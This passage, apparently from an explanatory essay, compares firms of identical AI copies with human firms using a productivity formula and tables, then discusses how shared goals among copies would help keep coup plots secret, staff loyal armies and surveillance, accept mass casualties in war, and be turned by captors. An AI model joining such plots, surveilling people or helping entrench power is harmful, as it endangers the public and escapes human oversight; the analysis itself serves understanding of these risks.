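|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 | 153 | 1.5-fold |
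| 57 | 73 | 179 | 2.4-fold |
| 1,000 | 37 | 169 | 4.6-fold |
| 10,000 | 21 | 158 | 7.6-fold |

The AI firm's advantage grows mostly because the human firm becomes less productive per worker as it gets larger. A human firm of 10,000 is about a fifth as productive per worker as a firm of six, so its workers would have to be almost five times as competent to match the smaller firm. This conflicts with the pattern among real firms, where large ones tend to be more productive than small ones. Better-run firms grow larger, which hides some of the losses from size, but here it would have to hide a loss of about 80%. If the 10,000 people could work in separate teams of six without losing anything, the AI firm's advantage would shrink from 7.6-fold to 1.6-fold.

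Imas and colleagues call the formula a little "ad hoc" and use it to illustrate their argument rather than to make estimates. Both values of *y* are for humans in a hypothetical economy. For current AI teams, they cite measurements of only 0.48 to 0.68, which don't count the time that teams save.

A *y* close to 0.97 would fit large human firms better than 0.75, because it would imply that a firm of 10,000 is slightly more productive per worker than a firm of six. AI copies with a *y* of 1 would have only a 1.3-fold advantage over such a firm. The advantage could still be much larger if the copies' *y* were well above 1.

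The formula can also extend the middle estimate to organizations of other sizes. If 1.26 is the right multiplier for an organization of 100 workers, which corresponds to a difference in *y* of 0.05, the advantage would be about 1.6-fold at 10,000 workers and twofold at a million. This allows for size more cautiously than using the gap between 0.75 and 0.97, but it still assumes that the formula has the right form.

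Equal competence is also a large assumption. In the same model, coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers the reverse. Because a firm needs both skills, a firm of only coders has a competence of 1.8, while an equal mix of coders and writers has 5. An AI system that scored 4 at both tasks would easily outperform any of these people alone, but a firm of its copies would be less competent than the mixed human team. Every copy has the same weaknesses, so adding more copies does not compensate for them. A company could add a different AI system that is strong where the first is weak, but it would then have to make sure that the two systems shared goals.

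### Secrets and defections

Some effects of conflicting goals can't be measured as a share of output. If 500 people plan a coup and one of them warns the government, the plot may fail even though the other 499 did everything asked of them. Suppose each member has a 1 percent chance of leaking the plan within a year, independently of the others. A group of 100 has a 37 percent chance of keeping the secret for that year (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a group of 500 has less than a 1 percent chance.

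Copies with the same goals and similar experiences would mostly make the same choice. In the extreme case, they would all talk or all stay silent, so 500 copies, each with a 1 percent chance of talking, would keep the secret 99 percent of the time. In such a plot, shared goals could turn near-certain failure into likely success without making anyone more productive. Real copies would be less uniform because different prompts and tasks could lead some to decide differently. Shared goals would also not prevent accidental leaks.

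Armies and police forces depend on loyalty in a similar way. A ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd needs enough of them to obey. Shulman argued that a government could staff its army, police and bureaucracy with copies of one loyal mind, and replace them often enough to keep them loyal. Each resident might even have a copy watching them. He noted that this could protect a liberal constitution or make a dictatorship permanent.

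Shulman expected superorganisms to accept losses in war that human soldiers would not. In his example, a country can destroy its enemy with a surprise attack, but retaliation will kill 90 percent of its own inhabitants. People who value their own lives would see this as a disaster, but a superorganism could treat it as a temporary loss and replace its dead members once it had built new computers. Hanson agreed that coordination can bring huge gains in war, but doubted that it requires such complete agreement about values. Human armies use pay, discipline and loyalty to a small unit to persuade people to risk their lives.

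Uniform loyalty has a weakness that a mixed human force lacks. An enemy who captured one copy could run it through thousands of staged situations, much as Shulman suggests its own side would, until some argument or trick made it change sides. The same approach might then work on all the other copies.
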